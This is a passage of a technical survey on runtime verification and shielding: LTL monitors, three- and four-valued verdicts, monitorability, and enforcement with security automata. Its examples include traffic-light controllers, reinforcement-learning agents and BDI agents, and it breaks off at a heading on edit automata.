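# Runtime verification and shielding: enforcing safety while reactive systems, learning agents and BDI agents run

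## Background: specifications, running systems and three kinds of agent

Runtime verification checks a program or machine against a formal specification while it runs. A monitor reads the system's behaviour step by step and reports whether the specification still holds. Runtime enforcement also intervenes, so that the system's external behaviour satisfies the specification even when the system alone would have violated it. A shield is an enforcer that blocks or changes a system's outputs. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error. Since 2022 researchers have also built shields for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among plans that a programmer wrote. All of this work draws on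 a theory of specifications from the 1970s and 1980s.

### Why check a system while it runs

The alternative is to prove the system correct before it runs. Model checking does this automatically for finite-state systems. A program takes a model of the system and a property, and searches every computation the model allows for a violation. But a design with only 100 one-bit registers can have 2^100 states, about 10^30. According to *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010), even clever symbolic methods, which handle whole sets of states at once, cannot in practice cope with this "state explosion" in very large systems.

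Reactive synthesis generates the system from its specification, so the result is correct by construction. But it needs a specification that describes every aspect of the design, and Bloem and colleagues point out that writing one can be as hard as building the design. Synthesis also takes a lot of computation. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* that the classical method translates the specification into an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A shield for a few critical properties avoids both problems, because its construction can ignore the design's internal workings and its other requirements.

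Sometimes there is no model to check. For example, a manufacturer who buys a circuit block may never see its source code. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, add the case of a program whose behaviour depends on an environment that nobody can describe precisely. Even a sound proof may not hold for the running system, Leucker explains in *ERCIM News*, because the compiler may have bugs or the actual execution environment may differ from the expected one.

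Checking a single run is also easier than checking a whole system. Model checking tests whether all of a system's traces lie inside the set of allowed traces, while a runtime check tests whether one observed trace does. Leucker and Schallhart note that the first problem, inclusion, is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic finite automata, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The second, membership of a single word, takes only polynomial time. However, a runtime check gives no information about runs that have not happened.

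### Reactive systems and their traces

Much of the theory concerns reactive systems. In their textbook on verifying these systems, Manna and Pnueli define a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment, rather than computing a final value and stopping. Their examples include air traffic control and nuclear reactor control. Pnueli (1977) observed in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* that halting is abnormal for an operating system, so a definition of correctness based only on final results does not apply to it.

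Bloem and colleagues model a reactive system as a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states. At each step the machine reads an input, emits an output that depends on the input and the current state, and moves to the next state. The sequence of input-output pairs is its trace. In theory the trace is infinite, but an observer sees only a finite prefix.

Their running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The input $p$ is true when an emergency vehicle approaches. The output $h$ is true when the highway has a green light, and $f$ is true when the farm road does. A real controller might also use pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather to optimise traffic flow. Whatever else it does, the controller must meet three requirements: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have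 red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other.

### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for such requirements. Its most common form in this field is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false at a position in an infinite trace. Besides the ordinary connectives ("and", "or", "not", "implies"), LTL has four main operators:

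- $X a$ ("next"): $a$ holds at the next step.
- $G a$ ("always"): $a$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F a$ ("eventually"): $a$ holds now or at some later step.
- $a\,U\,b$ ("until"): $b$ holds now or at some later step, and $a$ holds at every step before that one.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example $G(r \lor X g)$, which means that at every position, $r$ holds or $g$ holds one step later. Take a trace that starts with $r$ alone, then nothing, then $g$ alone. The first position passes because $r$ holds there, and the second passes because $g$ holds at the third. The third position has no $r$, so $g$ must hold at the fourth.

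The requirements for the traffic lights become

$$G\,\neg(h \land f), \qquad G(p \to \neg h \land \neg f), \qquad G(h \to X \neg f) \land G(f \to X \neg h).$$

The first two formulas each restrict single steps, so a lookup table could check them. Such properties are called invariants. The last formula relates one step to the next, so checking it requires memory. Alshiekh and colleagues draw the same contrast between the rule that a water tank's level must never fall below one litre and the rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

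### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Suppose the controller gives the highway a green light and, at the next step, gives the farm road a green light. Nothing it does afterwards can make the trace satisfy the third requirement. Kupferman and Vardi call a finite trace a bad prefix if no continuation can turn it into an allowed trace. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix. In one of their examples, the only allowed traces are the endless sequence of 0s and the endless sequence of 1s. Any other endless sequence of 0s and 1s contains 01 or 10, and the part of the sequence up to that point is a bad prefix.

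Now suppose a sensor $c$ reports cars waiting on the farm road, and the requirement is $G(c \to F f)$, which means that whenever a car waits, the farm road eventually gets a green light. No finite trace refutes this formula, because even after a car has waited a thousand steps, the light can still change at the next one.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the contrast into the definitions still in use. Let $S$ be the set of program states, $S^*$ the finite sequences and $S^\omega$ the infinite sequences over it, and let a property $P$ be a set of infinite sequences. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if every violation has a bad prefix,

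$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

and a liveness property if no finite sequence is ever beyond repair,

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing" and a liveness property requires some "good thing". Neither definition depends on whether anyone is harmed. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served as a safety property, because serving a later request before an earlier one is an identifiable and irreversible event. "The ambulance eventually reaches the hospital" is a liveness property, even if a patient's life depends on it.

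Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. It is a liveness requirement that a drone eventually reach its destination, but it becomes a safety requirement if the drone must arrive within 30 minutes, an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), because any violation can be detected once the 30 minutes have passed. Zhu and colleagues defend their restriction to safety formulas by arguing that in many applications the specification has to state by when something good must happen, not just that it eventually will.

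Many properties belong to neither class. A violation of $a\,U\,b$ has a bad prefix if $a$ stops holding before $b$ occurs, but not if $a$ holds forever and $b$ never occurs. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result can also be shown with prefixes. Let $\bar P$ contain every infinite trace that has no bad prefix for $P$; this is the smallest safety property containing $P$. Let $L$ contain every infinite trace except those in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. The intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is then $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in $L$. If the finite trace is bad for $P$, all its continuations lie outside $\bar P$ and so inside $L$. If it is not bad, some continuation lies in $P$, which is part of $L$. $\bar P$ is the part of the requirement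 whose violations an observer can detect in finite time.

Recognising a bad prefix can take some reasoning. Kupferman and Vardi discuss a formula of the form $G(a \lor (X b \land X \neg b))$. A single step where $a$ is false is already a bad prefix, because the formula then requires $b$ to be both true and false at the next step. A checker that waits until that next step to find the contradiction reports the violation one step late. A prefix that is not bad may still become bad as the run continues, so many monitors have a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false.

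### From a formula to a safety automaton

A safety property must be expressed as an automaton before a tool can check it step by step. A safety automaton has a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition for each combination of state and input-output pair, and a subset of states marked safe. A trace satisfies the property exactly when the automaton stays in safe states while reading the whole trace.

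Kupferman and Vardi describe a way to get such a machine from an LTL formula. A standard translation first yields a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if at least one of its possible runs visits accepting states infinitely often. Its size can be exponential in the length of the formula. The subset construction then produces a deterministic machine, in which each state is the set of all states the Büchi automaton could be in after the prefix read so far. A prefix is bad exactly when the Büchi automaton accepts no continuation from any state in the set reached. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so all the sets reached by bad prefixes can merge into a single error state. The remaining sets are the safe states.

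The two steps together can produce a machine of size $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ for a formula of length $n$. Kupferman and Vardi also proved a doubly exponential lower bound, $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}}$, for automata that recognise all the bad prefixes, so no construction can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case. Small specifications often produce small machines. The three traffic-light requirements need only three safe states and an error state. In the table below, "gr" means green for the highway and red for the farm road, and "rg" means the reverse.

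| Current state | Both lights red | gr, no emergency | rg, no emergency | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | Both red | Highway green | Farm road green | Error |
| Highway green | Both red | Highway green | Error | Error |
| Farm road green | Both red | Error | Farm road green | Error |
| Error | Error | Error | Error | Error |

The bad prefix from before, gr followed by rg, takes the automaton from "Both red" to "Highway green" and then to "Error".

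### Learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. The standard model of its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, s_I, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R})$ with a set of states $S$, an initial state $s_I$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a function $\mathcal{P}$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a function $\mathcal{R}$ that assigns a numerical reward to each transition. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the states are cells of a grid and a drone chooses to fly north; with some probability it does, and otherwise the wind carries it diagonally, perhaps into a building. The agent looks for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor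 $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Rewards alone do not make such an agent safe. It has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them may be dangerous. A penalty for crashing discourages crashes but does not rule them out. Because the agent maximises its reward on average, it may accept a small chance of crashing in return for a shorter route. The states and actions of a run still form a trace, so the same LTL formulas and safety automata apply.

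### BDI agents

A BDI agent's behaviour comes from a program that people can read. Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, set out the vocabulary using AgentSpeak(L), an abstract language for programming such agents. Beliefs are facts that the agent currently holds about itself, other agents and its environment. Goals are what it tries to achieve. A plan has a triggering event, a context and a body, as in this plan for a delivery robot:

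`+!deliver(P) : charged <- pick_up(P); !reach(address); hand_over(P)`

The trigger is the arrival of the goal to deliver parcel P. The agent may choose the plan only if the context, `charged`, follows from its beliefs. The body is a sequence of steps, which can be actions, changes to the beliefs, or further goals. When the robot reaches the step `!reach(address)`, it selects a plan for that goal and places it on top of the delivery plan, which waits until the new plan finishes. This stack of partly executed plans is an intention, and an agent can have several at once.

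Ferrando and Cardoso point out that the agent checks a plan's context only before the plan starts. If the robot's battery runs down halfway to the address, the condition `charged` does not stop the plan. A context also refers only to beliefs, so it cannot require actions to happen in a certain order, such as looking both ways before crossing a road.

### Proving, detecting and preventing

In this literature, claims about "safety" can refer to any of three tasks. One is proving a property in advance. Such a proof covers every run of a model, including runs that will never happen, and applies to the real system only to the extent that the model represents it accurately. Ferrando and Cardoso consider this approach suitable for BDI agents whose state space is small enough to keep the problem tractable.

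Detecting violations during a run involves checking the system itself and requires no model of it. Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification to this detection, with a monitor that typically does not influence the execution. When a monitor reports that green has passed directly from the highway to the farm road, drivers on both roads have already seen the lights. Not everyone defines runtime verification this way. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* warns of disagreement over the basic terms, and the abstract of a lecture at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, classifies shielding as a runtime verification method.

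Prevention has to happen before the bad prefix is complete. For the traffic lights this is easy, because turning both lights red is permitted in every safe state. Alshiekh and colleagues give a harder case, a car heading for a cliff. The safety automaton reaches its error state only when the car goes over the edge, but the last chance to brake comes much earlier, while the trace still contains no violation. To find that moment, a shield's designer needs a description of how the car and the road respond to each action. The designer then solves a safety game on this description, assuming the worst about everything outside the agent's control. The description can be far smaller than a full model, since it may leave out features that don't affect safety. But Könighofer and colleagues stress that the resulting guarantee is always relative to the description. If the description omits something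 that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

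## Runtime verification: monitors and their verdicts

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart distinguish online monitoring, which follows an execution as it grows, from offline monitoring, which reads recorded executions such as log files. In both cases, a tool usually generates the monitor from a formula. An earlier version (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) limited runtime verification to detection. The later version adds that most tools let users supply code that runs when the monitor finds a violation.

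### Differences from testing and model checking

Like testing, runtime verification examines only some of a system's executions. In ordinary testing, a tester fixes a finite set of inputs and the outputs the system should produce. In oracle-based testing, the tester supplies only the inputs, and a program called an oracle observes the system and checks its behaviour, so the oracle is effectively a monitor. According to Bauer and colleagues, testing and runtime verification differ mainly in emphasis. Testers usually write an oracle directly, whereas runtime verification tools generate monitors from a specification. Testers also look for inputs that exercise the system thoroughly, while a monitor works with whatever inputs arrive.

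Model checking covers all executions of a model, and it can also establish facts about infinite behaviour that a monitor cannot. If a finite-state system returns to an earlier state, it can repeat the same loop forever, and some model checkers rely on this. A monitor observes only the values of a few variables, and these can repeat even when the system's full state does not. For example, a traffic-light controller might show red on both roads at two successive steps while an internal timer advances, so the repeated observation does not show that both lights could stay red forever.

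Generating a monitor may be slow, but it happens once. The monitor then runs alongside the system, so the important measures are its memory use and the work it does for each event.

### Three verdicts for a finite trace

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but a monitor has only a finite prefix. Bauer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a known problem in C++. A C++ program initialises its static objects before its main function starts, in an order the language leaves undefined. If a thread starts during this phase, it may try to use a lock that does not exist yet. The requirement is $\neg \mathit{spawn}\;U\;\mathit{init}$, meaning that no thread starts until initialisation has finished. While neither event has happened, the verdict "true" would wrongly imply that the danger is over, and "false" would report a violation that has not occurred.

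Their solution, first proposed in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, adds a third verdict. For a finite trace $u$ and a formula $\varphi$,

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } u\sigma \models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } u\sigma \not\models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma,\\ ? & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

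The verdict is "false" exactly for the bad prefixes of $\varphi$. It is "true" for good prefixes, those for which every continuation satisfies $\varphi$. Both verdicts are final, because any trace that extends a longer prefix also extends the shorter one. They also come as early as possible, at the first step after which no continuation can change whether the trace satisfies $\varphi$.

A monitor cannot compute these verdicts by combining the verdicts of subformulas. Before the first event, $p$ and $\neg p$ are both inconclusive, but $p \lor \neg p$ is already true. Some tools search for violations by following a formula's syntax, and they can miss violations as a result. For example, $G(p \lor F\,\mathit{false})$ is equivalent to $Gp$, because "false" never becomes true, so the first step without $p$ completes a bad prefix. A checker that follows the syntax treats $F\,\mathit{false}$ as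 something that could still happen later, however long the trace, so it never reports the violation. Few people would write this formula on purpose, but Bauer and colleagues argue that users should not have to rewrite their specifications to suit the checker.

### From a formula to a monitor

The subset construction for safety automata keeps track of whether a trace can still satisfy $\varphi$. Bauer and colleagues keep track of $\neg\varphi$ in the same way:

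1. Translate $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ into two Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which the automaton accepts at least one infinite trace. A standard graph algorithm does this in linear time.
3. Reinterpret each automaton as a machine that reads finite traces and accepts when it can be in a marked state. The machine for $\varphi$ now accepts $u$ exactly when some continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$.
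4. Make both machines deterministic with the subset construction.
5. Run the two side by side. Output "false" if the machine for $\varphi$ rejects, "true" if the machine for $\neg\varphi$ rejects, and "?" if both accept.
6. Merge equivalent states, which gives the smallest deterministic monitor with these verdicts.

The two machines never both reject, because every infinite continuation satisfies either $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$.

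As with safety automata, steps 1 and 4 can each cause exponential growth, so the monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Once the monitor is built, each event takes only one table lookup, however long the trace is. A tool can instead skip step 4 and store the set of states that each nondeterministic machine could currently be in. This avoids the second exponential growth in memory, but the monitor must then update two sets at every event.

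Bauer and colleagues measured monitor sizes using a well-known survey of 447 temporal specifications, of which 108 were labelled as LTL and 97 of those were usable formulas. For 54 of the 97, the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols, and always fewer than the two Büchi automata together. For the other 43, the monitor had a single state with the output "?". The doubly exponential bound therefore seems to matter little for typical specifications.

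### Three formulas worked through

The invariant $G\,\neg(h \land f)$ requires that the highway and the farm road never have green together. Its automaton has one state and can stay there as long as the lights don't conflict. The automaton for the negation can loop until a conflict occurs and then accepts everything after it. At the start both automata can continue, so the verdict is "?". If both roads get green, the first automaton has no move left and the verdict becomes "false". The verdict never becomes "true", because the second automaton can always continue. The monitor has two states, and its output stays "?" as long as no conflict occurs.

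**An until formula.** For $\neg \mathit{spawn}\;U\;\mathit{init}$, the first automaton stays in its initial state while no thread starts, and moves to an all-accepting state when `init` occurs. The automaton for the negation stays in its initial state while `init` has not occurred, and moves to an all-accepting state if a thread starts without `init`. The first step at which either event occurs decides the verdict:

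| Observed at this step | Can the trace still satisfy the formula? | Can it still violate the formula? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | Yes | Yes | ? |
| `spawn` alone | No | Yes | False |
| `init`, with or without `spawn` | Yes | No | True |

A specifier might overlook the case in the last row, where a thread starts at the same step that initialisation finishes. The formula is still satisfied, because "until" requires $\neg \mathit{spawn}$ only at the earlier steps.

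The formula $GFp$ means that $p$ happens infinitely often. After any finite trace, $p$ could hold at every later step, which would satisfy the formula, or at no later step, which would violate it. Both automata can therefore always continue, so after step 6 the monitor has a single state and outputs "?" whatever it observes. The same is true of $G(c \to F f)$, the requirement that the farm road eventually gets a green light whenever a car waits there.

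### Monitorability

A prefix is ugly if no finite continuation turns it into a good or a bad prefix. After an ugly prefix, monitoring can stop, because the output will remain "?" forever. Following a definition by Pnueli and Zaks, Bauer and colleagues define a formula as monitorable if it has no ugly prefix:

$$\forall u\ \exists v:\ uv \text{ is a good prefix or } uv \text{ is a bad prefix.}$$

An inconclusive prefix is not necessarily ugly. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the example of a run of $p$'s under $p\,U\,q$, which becomes good if the next step has $q$ and bad if it has neither $p$ nor $q$. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) sorts inconclusive prefixes by whether they have good extensions, bad extensions, both or neither. A conflict-free run of the traffic lights has bad extensions but no good ones, so its monitor can never confirm the invariant.

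All safety properties are monitorable. So are their mirror images, the co-safety properties, for which every satisfying trace has a good prefix. In lecture notes called *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) classifies several small formulas:

| Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Gp$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $Fp$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $p\,U\,r$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $Fp \lor Gr$ | No | No | Yes |
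| $GFp$ | No | No | No |
| $Xp \lor GFp$ | No | No | No |

The formula $Fp \lor Gr$ is monitorable because a step where $p$ holds always satisfies it. But $p$ may never hold. In that case, the trace satisfies the formula if $r$ holds forever and violates it if $r$ never holds, yet the monitor outputs "?" at every step either way. Using a similar formula, Bauer and colleagues point out that a long run without an alarm gives some reason to think a safety property holds, since any violation would eventually show, but that with other monitorable properties the lack of an alarm may mean nothing.

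The last formula in the table, $Xp \lor GFp$, does not meet the definition, although its monitor can still be useful. The monitor returns "true" if $p$ holds at the second step. Otherwise, only $GFp$ remains and the prefix is ugly. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes weak monitorability, which accepts such formulas because it requires only that some prefix is not ugly.

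The definition can also be too broad. In *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015), Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz show that any property becomes monitorable if the alphabet contains an extra letter that every allowed trace must avoid. For example, $GFp$ is not monitorable, but $GFp \land G\neg c$ is, because an occurrence of $c$ after any prefix would violate it. The monitor only detects $c$ and gives no information about $p$, so Diekert and colleagues call this kind of monitor useless.

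Deciding whether a property is monitorable is PSPACE-complete if the property is given as a Büchi automaton. For an LTL formula, Diekert and colleagues showed only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential space, and Bollig still gives these bounds in 2026.

### Verdicts that can change back

In the survey, 43 of the usable formulas (44%) have no useful monitor, and many of these express ordinary requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) proposes a "robust" semantics for LTL that makes more formulas monitorable. An older approach treats the finite trace as if it were complete.

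Manna and Pnueli defined such a finite-trace semantics, often called FLTL. Under FLTL, $Fa$ is true only if $a$ holds somewhere in the trace seen so far, and $Ga$ is true if $a$ has held at every step so far. The last step has no next state, so FLTL has a strong "next" operator, which is false there, and a weak one, which is true. FLTL works well for the log of a program that has terminated, but if the trace is still growing, a verdict may change from "true" to "false" and back.

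In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart formulate two principles that FLTL violates. Impartiality forbids the verdicts "true" and "false" while some continuation could still lead to the opposite result. No semantics with only two truth values can be impartial. Anticipation requires a definite verdict as soon as all continuations agree. FLTL violates anticipation because, after a single step, it evaluates $X\,\mathit{true}$ to false, although every possible continuation satisfies it.

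The three-valued semantics meets both demands, but it lumps together situations that an operator would want to distinguish. Bauer and colleagues therefore combine the two in a four-valued logic, RV-LTL. If the three-valued verdict is "true" or "false", RV-LTL keeps it. If it is "?", the FLTL verdict decides between "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the requirement $G(c \to F f)$ the verdicts develop as follows:

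| Step | Observed | Three-valued | FLTL | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No car, farm road red | ? | True | Presumably true |
| 2 | Car waiting, farm road red | ? | False | Presumably false |
| 3 | Car waiting, farm road red | ? | False | Presumably false |
| 4 | No car waiting, farm road green | ? | True | Presumably true |
| 5 | Car waiting, farm road red | ? | False | Presumably false |

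"Presumably false" here means only that a car is still waiting for its green light, not that the light is unlikely to change.

### Early monitors for programs

Formulas about the past avoid the problem of unknown continuations. The requirement that green must not pass directly between the roads can also be written as the condition that, at every step, if one road has green now, the other did not have green one step ago. Each step either meets this condition or breaks it, and the monitor needs to remember only the previous lights. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) gives an algorithm that turns any past-time LTL formula into a small monitoring program.

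One of their examples is the requirement that whenever $p$ becomes true, $q$ has been true at some point, and since then the condition $r \lor s$ has not ended. The generated program stores one bit for each subformula at the current step and one for each at the previous step. At each event it computes the new bits from the smallest subformulas upwards. Let $E_t$ mean that $r \lor s$ ends at step $t$, and $I_t$ that $q$ has occurred and $r \lor s$ has not ended since. Then

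$$E_t = \neg(r_t \lor s_t) \land (r_{t-1} \lor s_{t-1}), \qquad I_t = (I_{t-1} \lor q_t) \land \neg E_t.$$

The program reports a violation if $p$ becomes true at a step where $I_t$ is false. This formula has nine subformulas, so the monitor needs 18 bits. In general, the monitor for a formula of size $m$ needs $2(m+1)$ bits and takes time proportional to $m$ for each event. Past-time formulas therefore avoid the doubly exponential growth that can occur with LTL monitors.

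The work was part of PathExplorer, a project at NASA's Ames Research Center to find errors in software. A tool inserted instructions into compiled Java programs to send an event whenever a chosen condition on the program's variables changed. An observer in a separate process checked the events. Havelund and Roşu accepted that this could not prove a program correct, and expected engineers to trade coverage for a method that works on large systems.

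### Monitors for agents and planners

In a multi-agent system, the messages between agents are often the easiest thing to observe. A protocol for these messages might require a seller to answer each request with an offer or a refusal. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi worked on monitors for such protocols based on a formalism called trace expressions. According to *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020), a trace expression denotes a set of event traces and so determines which events may come next. The monitor, written in the logic programming language Prolog, compares each observed event with those currently allowed. The agents may stop only if the remaining expression allows the empty trace. In the seller protocol, they may stop after an offer but not after an unanswered request. Costantini reports that in most experiments the checking time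 grew linearly with trace length.

For planners, a monitor can check the assumptions behind a plan, whereas a protocol monitor checks whether agents follow a rule. An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions using a model of what each action requires and changes. If the model assumes that a corridor is open when its door is locked, a plan that uses the corridor may be correct under the model but will fail in the building. A monitor can detect the mismatch by comparing the agent's perceptions with the assumed conditions, which gives the agent a reason to plan again.

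*Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) proposed checking a robot's decisions one at a time. The agents use GOAL, a language in which an agent derives its decisions by logic while running. The static version of the method generates every state the agents could reach and passes these states to a probabilistic model checker. The runtime version would take the current beliefs and goals from sensors, generate only the next state, and test whether it satisfies the safety conditions. This avoids state explosion, but the method can then check only invariants. Yang and Holvoet had applied an initial implementation of the static version to two example programs but had not yet fully built the runtime version. Initial tests suggested that the runtime version would be faster.

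Costantini argues that agents which learn, or which work in systems that others can join and leave, should check their own behaviour because they may form goals and plans that no designer foresaw. A constraint can have four parts: past events that activate it, a temporal property that must then hold, future events that are expected or that would make the property irrelevant, and a repair. For example, once a delivery robot has accepted a parcel, its battery might have to stay above 20% until it arrives, with a trip to the charging station as the repair. The agent checks its constraints when needed or at a chosen frequency, and pauses its other activities to do so. It can inspect internal states that an outside monitor might not see, and a repair can replace one of the agent's software components. Such repairs go beyond detecting violations towards enforcement, for which researchers use other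 formal models, such as edit automata.

All these checks give yes-or-no answers. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) proposes a monitor that reports how likely a BDI agent is to succeed, given its actions so far. Before deployment, an analyst describes the agent in a probabilistic language. A tool then explores every behaviour and stores the result as a Markov chain, a graph of states with a probability on each transition. While the agent runs, the monitor reads its logs, matches them to events in the chain and updates the chain. A probabilistic model checker then computes the chance of completing the task from the current point.

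Suppose a delivery robot has two plans and is equally likely to choose either. The first succeeds with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.6, so the chance of success before the choice is 0.775. When the monitor detects that the robot has chosen the second plan, the figure falls to 0.6, and an operator can step in before anything goes wrong. An ordinary model checker could compute the same probability, but someone would have to enter the new starting state by hand each time, which is slow and prone to error. Farrell and colleagues expect the runtime overhead to be negligible because the monitor never rebuilds the chain, but they report no measurements and were still analysing how well the method scales. Unlike ordinary monitoring, the method also needs a complete probabilistic model of the agent.

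### Monitoring with imperfect information

The monitors described so far observe every event in full, but an agent in a real environment usually observes only part of what happens. Bollig extends the three verdicts to this case. Given a model $S$ of the system and an observation $u$, the verdict is "true" if every trace of $S$ consistent with $u$ satisfies the formula, "false" if every such trace violates it, and "?" otherwise. The classical setting is the special case in which the monitor observes everything and $S$ allows every trace.

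Bollig discusses several small systems that normally show the signal $p$ at every step and can suffer one hidden error. In one, the signal changes permanently to $r$ two steps after the error, so an observer who sees $r$ can conclude that the error has occurred. In another, the signal remains $p$ after the error, so no monitor can distinguish a faulty run from a healthy one. In a third, the signal always changes to $r$ after the error, so the observer eventually learns of it, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

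Whether a property is monitorable thus depends on the system and the observer as well as the formula. Bollig proves that this is decidable for finite-state models. If events carry exact times, however, such problems quickly become undecidable when they also involve reasoning about what an observer knows.

A model can also allow stronger verdicts. In another of Bollig's examples, a system shows $p$ for a while, then exactly one of $r$ or an error $e$, and then $p$ forever. The property is that $e$ never occurs. Without a model, a monitor could never confirm this, because an error could always come later, but with the model the verdict becomes "true" as soon as $r$ appears. If the real system can fail after $r$, however, the monitor has confirmed a property that does not hold.

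## Runtime enforcement: which properties can be imposed

An enforcer sits between a system and the outside world. It reads the trace that the system tries to produce and passes on a trace that may differ. Much of the theory comes from computer security, where the system is an untrusted program and its trace is a sequence of actions such as opening a file or sending a message. The properties an enforcer can impose depend on what it may do to these actions and how long it may delay them.

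### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, make two demands of an enforcer. Soundness requires every output to satisfy the property. Transparency requires the enforcer to preserve the meaning of every trace that already satisfies it. For a property $P$, an input trace $\sigma$ and the resulting output $\tau$, the demands are

$$\text{soundness: } \tau \in P, \qquad \text{transparency: } \sigma \in P \Rightarrow \tau \cong \sigma.$$

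The relation $\cong$ holds between traces that have the same effect, and it depends on the system. For example, closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two unrelated files may not matter.

Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound, provided the empty trace satisfies the property, and one that changes nothing is transparent. For incorrect traces, the two requirements together demand only that the output be correct. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, mention a stricter interpretation, in which the output should be the longest correct prefix of the input.

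A stricter version of transparency, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, requires the enforcer to pass on each action of a correct trace before it examines the next one. Interactive programs often need this because an action may have to return a value before the program can continue.

In this setting a finite trace can be a complete execution, since a program may stop after any action. If the property requires a program to close every file it opens, a trace that ends with an open file violates it. However, the trace is not a bad prefix, because the program could still close the file next. Many differences between enforcers concern such temporary violations.

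### Security automata

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way. Schneider specified the policies with security automata, which resemble the safety automata described earlier but have no transition for a forbidden step.

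One of these automata forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. It starts in a state that permits every action, and a file read takes it to a state that permits everything except sending. Before each program step, the enforcer looks for a matching transition. If it finds one, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program.

Schneider showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

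1. The enforcer observes a single execution, so the policy must be a condition on individual traces. This excludes many rules about information flow, because whether a secret influences an output depends on what the output would have been in other executions.
2. The enforcer has no information about the future. If a finite trace violates the policy, the program might stop there, so the enforcer must prevent that trace even if some continuation would be correct. The policy must therefore forbid all continuations of a forbidden trace.
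3. The enforcer can reject a trace only after finitely many steps, so every forbidden infinite trace must have a forbidden finite prefix.

Together these conditions define a safety property. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. After payment, a security automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can simply stop.

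Halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a rule may say that no user can wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation shows in a finite trace, but halting cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. Halting does work if the limit counts the program's execution steps instead. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

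Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), consider an enforcer that can prevent any action and must leave correct traces unchanged. They show that, by halting, it can enforce exactly the safety properties that the empty trace satisfies and for which an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is correct.

All these results assume that the enforcer receives every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with the enforcer. In the file example, "sending" must cover every way the program could send a message. Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep inside the program.

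### Edit automata

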